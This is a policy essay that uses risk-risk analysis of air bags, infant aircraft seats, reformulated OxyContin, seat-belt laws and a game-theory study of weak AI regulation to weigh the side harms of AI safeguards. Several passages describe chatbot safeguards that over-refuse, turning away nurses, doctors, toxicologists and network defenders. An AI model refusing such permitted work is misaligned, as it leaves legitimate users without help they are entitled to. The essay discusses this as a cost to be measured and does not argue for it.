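In 1984, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, required carmakers to protect people in the front seats automatically, with air bags or automatic seat belts. Congress then required air bags in new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*.

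Manufacturers certified air bags by crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour, once with belted dummies and once with unbelted ones. The unbelted test made sense in the 1980s, because only 14% of drivers wore a belt in 1983. But a bag has to fill very fast to cushion a large, unbelted adult. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, explains that some designs inflated so forcefully that they endangered anyone within the first two or three inches of their path. Babies in rear-facing seats were always too close, unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel.

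NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that by 1 January 2009 air bags had saved an estimated 28,244 people and killed 296 (191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers), or about 95 lives saved for each death. Investigators confirmed each death individually, but the number of lives saved is a statistical estimate. NHTSA now credits frontal air bags with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years.

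The ratio of lives saved to lives lost was much worse for passengers, and early air bags did children more harm than good. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 164 passengers, but it had already identified 31 crashes in which a passenger air bag killed a child. Kahane reports that children up to 12 were more likely to die in a car with an air bag than in one without. From 1990 to 2003, 42 babies died in frontal crashes in seats with early air bags, and 27 of them would have survived without the bag. Of the 29,361 drivers who died, only 78 would have survived without it.

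NHTSA warned parents about rear-facing seats in 1991 and confirmed the first death of a child in 1993, but it did not change its crash test until March 1997, when it let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a test in which the car slowed more gradually. Most manufacturers responded by making their air bags less forceful, and the average peak pressure fell by 13%.

The agency predicted that the redesign would prevent 44% of air-bag deaths among children aged 1 to 12, but feared that deaths among unbelted adults could rise by as much as 16%. Between 1998 and 2003, air bags killed 83% fewer children per registered vehicle in models certified under the new test than in older ones, while the overall risk to adults did not change significantly.

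Parents also changed their behaviour. The share of those surveyed who thought it was safe for young children to ride in front of an air bag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. Carmakers later phased in air bags that switch off or inflate gently when a child is in the seat. Confirmed air-bag deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008.

The air bags passed their official test while endangering people the test did not represent. China's refusal test for chatbots has a similar gap, since it does not have to include the questions that nurses ask. To remedy the air bag problem, NHTSA changed the test, and an AI regulator could likewise add questions that nurses, toxicologists and network defenders ask.

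The comparison with cars is weaker here because harm from AI safeguards is harder to document. Every fatal crash in the United States goes into a national database, and investigators can examine the wreck. When a chatbot refuses to help a doctor, the only record may be in the developer's logs. AI safeguards also face attackers who look for ways around them, which air bags did not. But a developer can correct a classifier for every user at once, whereas old cars stay on the road for decades.

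### Why US regulators did not require child seats on aircraft

American airlines let an adult hold a child under two during a flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that a child seat is safer, but has declined to require one because parents would have to buy another ticket and some would drive instead. *Child Restraint Systems* (FAA, 2005) withdrew a rulemaking that the agency had begun in 1998. The agency's head, Marion Blakey, said that if the extra fare made families drive, "we're inadvertently putting too many families at risk" (Shackelford, *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft*, 2005). The exemption remains in force (Kaufman, *Allow Carriers on Planes*, 2026).

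Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch to driving before a mandate cost more lives than it saved. They began with the benefit:

**lives saved per year = N × d × v × (r₁ − r₂)**

Here *N* is the number of times a child under two boards a plane each year, 6.5 million, and *d* is the death rate, 27.7 per 100 million boardings. The share of deaths that occur in crashes with survivors, *v*, is 0.3. A child's risk of dying in such a crash, relative to the average passenger's, is *r₁* = 1.25 on a lap and *r₂* = 0.5 in a child seat. The result is about 0.405 lives saved a year, or four in a decade.

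The published inputs also give the harm if every family drove. Newman and colleagues assumed 300 extra miles of driving for each boarding, or 1.95 billion miles a year. They started from the national average of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and raised it by half because these cars would carry more people. They then multiplied it by about 0.29, because parents of young children tend to be sober and would often use safer roads. This gives 12.9 road deaths a year. The families would also avoid 5.4 deaths in the air, leaving a net increase of 7.5. The mandate therefore breaks even when the share of families who switch is

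**0.405 ÷ 7.5 = 5.4%**

| Assumption | Share of families who can switch before deaths rise |
|---|---|
| Base case | 5.4% |
| 200 extra miles per boarding instead of 300 | About 13% |
| Families' risk per mile is a fifth of the national average | About 12% |
| Families' risk per mile equals the national average | About 1% |

The conclusion that a mandate would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on how many families would switch to driving, which Newman and colleagues did not estimate. They cite a 1995 FAA model that estimated about 20% would. FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated 14%, assuming a 45% increase in the average family's fares. It concluded that a mandate would cause 72 additional deaths over ten years and save at most one infant.

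The 14% figure is largely a judgment. The FAA assumed that a third of flying families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles. It thought this might be too low, because 95% of all travellers already drive trips of that length. But families who fly a short distance when nearly everyone else drives may have a strong reason to fly.

The studies' estimates of the harm differ even when the same share of families switches from flying to driving. If 14% switch, Newman and colleagues' figures imply about 0.7 additional deaths a year, while the FAA's estimate is about seven. The FAA assumed longer drives and a higher death rate per mile, and did not subtract any deaths in the air. That omission matters less than the two assumptions because flying had become much safer by then.

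The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not make rules, rejected the FAA's argument. NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) examined what happened when many people stopped flying after the September 2001 attacks. Domestic boardings fell by 8.3% between 2000 and 2002, but road deaths among children under five fell too, from 539 to 472. These figures do not rule out the effect the FAA feared, because a few additional deaths a year would not show up in a total that was already falling for other reasons, including better use of car seats.

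The board's staff also argued that it is unfair for airlines to make passengers stow a bag the size of a baby but let them hold the baby. A parent may reasonably think that every passenger deserves a restraint, even if a mandate would increase total deaths. Letting parents use an empty neighbouring seat for free would protect some children without pushing families onto the road. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA found this far better than a mandate.

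An AI regulator could use the same method without knowing how many users will leave a restricted system. Suppose an identity check on a companion app with a million users prevents ten serious harms a year, and a rival app without safeguards causes one additional serious harm a year for every 5,000 users. If all the users moved, the rival would cause 200 additional serious harms a year, so the check would do more harm than good if more than about 5% of them moved.

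However, the FAA had decades of data on deaths in aircraft and cars. Nobody has comparable figures for two chatbots, so an AI regulator would have to guess both how many users would leave and how risky the rival is. The FAA also only had to consider families, but many AI safeguards must stop attackers, who may be more willing to switch than honest users.

### OxyContin users who moved to heroin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller whose tablets release the drug slowly. People who misused the original tablet crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, chose to replace it with a version that is hard to crush and turns to gel in water. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the new tablet, but no general mandate required painkillers to deter abuse. In 2013, the FDA refused to allow generic copies of the original, which gave the company's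 choice some regulatory force.

The new tablet reduced misuse of OxyContin, but many users switched to heroin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Misuse fell further in states where it had been more common, and heroin deaths rose more there. The paper attributes up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths over the next three years to the new tablet. It found less evidence that the tablet changed total overdose deaths.

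Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion from the timing. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They climbed faster in places where people had more access to heroin and prescription opioids before the reformulation. By their estimate, a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablet prevented.

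This is stronger evidence of substitution than anything available for AI, but neither study was a randomised trial. States with more OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways, and officials were closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely at about the same time. Most deaths in the first few years were also among people who were already misusing opioids. If the harder tablet kept teenagers from starting, much of that benefit would come later.

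In the first section's formula, *s* is the share of blocked people who switch and do the same harm elsewhere. Heroin shows that the substitute can be more dangerous. If it does *k* times as much harm, the first term becomes

**B(1 − s·k)h**

If 80% of users switch to a drug that is 1.5 times as deadly, *s·k* is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and deaths among the group rise by 20%. Harm could rise in the same way if lonely teenagers leave a restricted chatbot for one that encourages self-harm. A rise is less likely with attackers, because the open-weight models they can move to are usually weaker than the newest closed ones, so *k* is usually below 1.

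Addiction also makes the comparison less exact. Someone in withdrawal will look hard for another opioid, while a curious amateur may give up when a chatbot refuses to help with malware. In both cases, though, the number of blocked attempts is a poor measure of success. Purdue could have cited the fall in OxyContin misuse while total deaths stayed the same, and an AI company can report thousands of blocked requests without knowing whether attacks fell.

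### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

A safety measure can also fail if people respond to it by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that this had happened with cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths in the United States would have been 20% higher without the safety devices the government required. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. His national data suggested that the rules saved some car occupants, but that there were more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. Data comparing states did not show the same pattern.

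His explanation was that drivers who feel better protected drive faster or less carefully. This is plausible, but his estimate depended on correctly predicting how many people would have died without the rules. Seat-belt laws allowed a better test because American states introduced them at different times.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used these differences to test whether belts made drivers careless. If they did, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since a driver's belt doesn't protect them. The study found no significant evidence of this, and found that belts reduced total deaths, although by less than NHTSA had estimated. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law, compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, and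 found that the law did not make Newfoundland's drivers take more risks.

Drivers offset little of the benefit of safety mandates by taking more risks, but AI developers could offset more. A careless driver can die in a crash, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company. Developers also use safeguards to justify taking more risk. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions, for example, let it release Fable 5 sooner, much as better brakes let a driver go faster. The earlier release may still be worthwhile, but an assessment of the safeguard should compare releasing the guarded model with the delay that would have occurred without the safeguard.

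The seat-belt studies also suggest that researchers could look for such an offset in risks that a safeguard does not cover. If a company adds a biology classifier and then spends less on preventing fraud, an increase in fraud would be analogous to an increase in pedestrian deaths.

### How a weak rule can make an AI product less safe

Companies may also respond to a rule by leaving safety work to someone else. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. One player develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as healthcare and sells the product. Each can pay to improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue.

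The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety. The general developer then chooses how much to invest, and the specialist adds to the result. A rule *backfires* if the finished product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

A simplified example with two companies, which leaves out performance, shows how this can happen. Each unit of safety earns each company 4, and a company that adds *x* units pays *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 2 units, because up to that point another small improvement earns more than it costs. The product's safety level is then 4, and each company's profit is 4 × 4 − 2² = 12.

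Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 3.5. The general developer can add no safety itself, knowing that the specialist has to reach that level alone, and earn 4 × 3.5 = 14, more than before. The specialist still makes a small profit but has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the product's safety falls from 4 to 3.5.

| Rule | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
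|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Finished product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Developer must reach 3, finished product 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

The last row shows the paper's more encouraging result. If the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, each can invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage, and both can earn more from a safer product. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a broad class of such games. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least the level the companies would have reached anyway, or if it applies only to the general developer.

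New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots impose duties on the companies that operate the chatbots, some of which may use another company's AI model. The developer of that model could decide to leave suicide prevention to the operators. The paper uses a theoretical model to explain why this might happen, but gives no real case of it.

The result also depends on the simplifying assumptions that safety is a single number and that the companies know each other's costs and obey the rule. A real developer may also worry about lawsuits or its reputation, or may serve many unregulated customers who want a safe model. The paper notes that adapting a model can damage its existing safeguards, but the game leaves this out. The analysis is about what companies invest in safety, so it doesn't cover users who switch systems or safeguards that refuse too much.

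### Is risk-risk analysis biased against regulation?

Choosing examples of safety measures that backfired can make regulation look worse than it is. Rascoff and Revesz argue that risk-risk analysis has this bias because its users look for side harms and neglect side benefits. They see no general reason to expect side effects to be mostly bad. An analyst who counts only the bad ones will reject some rules that would do more good than harm.

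After air bags killed some children, a national campaign persuaded parents to seat children in the back, which is safer even in a car without air bags. In crash data from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001. A count of the people air bags saved and killed would leave out any children whom the back seat saved from other fatal injuries.

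An ancillary benefit can also make an AI safeguard worthwhile when it would otherwise do more harm than good. In the first section's example, the classifier did slightly more harm than good when *h* was $100 and *l* was $1, with a net loss of $495. If its logs also helped the company stop one $1,000 fraud, the classifier would produce a net gain of $505.

The best reply to Rascoff and Revesz is to accept their correction and count a rule's side benefits as well as its side harms. This doesn't weaken the case against a particular rule if its side harms are larger. By the FAA's estimate for child seats, for instance, having no mandate would still be better unless the mandate brought a benefit worth dozens of lives.

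The economist Albert Hirschman was also suspicious of such arguments, because he found in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform had used the same few for two centuries. One, which he called the *perversity thesis*, is that an attempt to improve something will make it worse, as in the argument against child seats on aircraft. Another, the *futility thesis*, is that the attempt will change nothing, as in Peltzman's claim about car safety.

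Hirschman argued that people claim reforms will backfire so readily that the claim's popularity is no evidence that it is true, though he did not deny that reforms sometimes do backfire. By the same reasoning, the popularity of the claim doesn't show that it is false. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, published the argument that child seats would push families onto the roads, but so did the FAA, which regulates airlines. Judging the argument requires examining the estimate of how many families would drive, whoever made it.

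It also helps to ask whether the critic would support a version of the rule without the side effect. Someone who opposes mandatory child seats on planes only because families might drive instead should welcome letting them use empty seats for free. Someone who objects to a cyber classifier because it blocks defenders should be willing to consider one that lets verified defenders through. If they reject every alternative, their objection probably has little to do with the side effect.

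### What US guidance requires

The US government has adopted much of Rascoff and Revesz's correction. *Circular A-4* is the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing major rules. Under the 2003 version, agencies are instructed to consider important ancillary benefits as well as countervailing risks. John Graham, who had developed risk tradeoff analysis with Wiener, headed the office that oversaw this guidance.

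The circular's example is fuel economy standards for light trucks. Better fuel economy can reduce pollution from refineries, an ancillary benefit, but it can also make the trucks less safe, a countervailing risk. Agencies should apply the same standards of evidence to side effects as to a rule's main benefits and costs. They may leave out minor or highly speculative effects.

The Biden administration replaced the 2003 instructions in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate them, so they are current again.

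A federal agency that wrote a major rule requiring AI models to refuse hacking requests would have to consider the defenders the rule might block, as well as benefits such as the discovery of other crimes. The exception for speculative effects could lead the agency to ignore a serious harm to defenders because nobody had measured it, or to ignore a very unlikely catastrophe that the safeguard might prevent.

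Circular A-4 does not cover most of the safeguards that now restrict AI systems, because companies adopted them voluntarily. It also does not cover an order against a single company, because it applies to general rules. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 without publishing an estimate of what the order would prevent or whom it would hurt.
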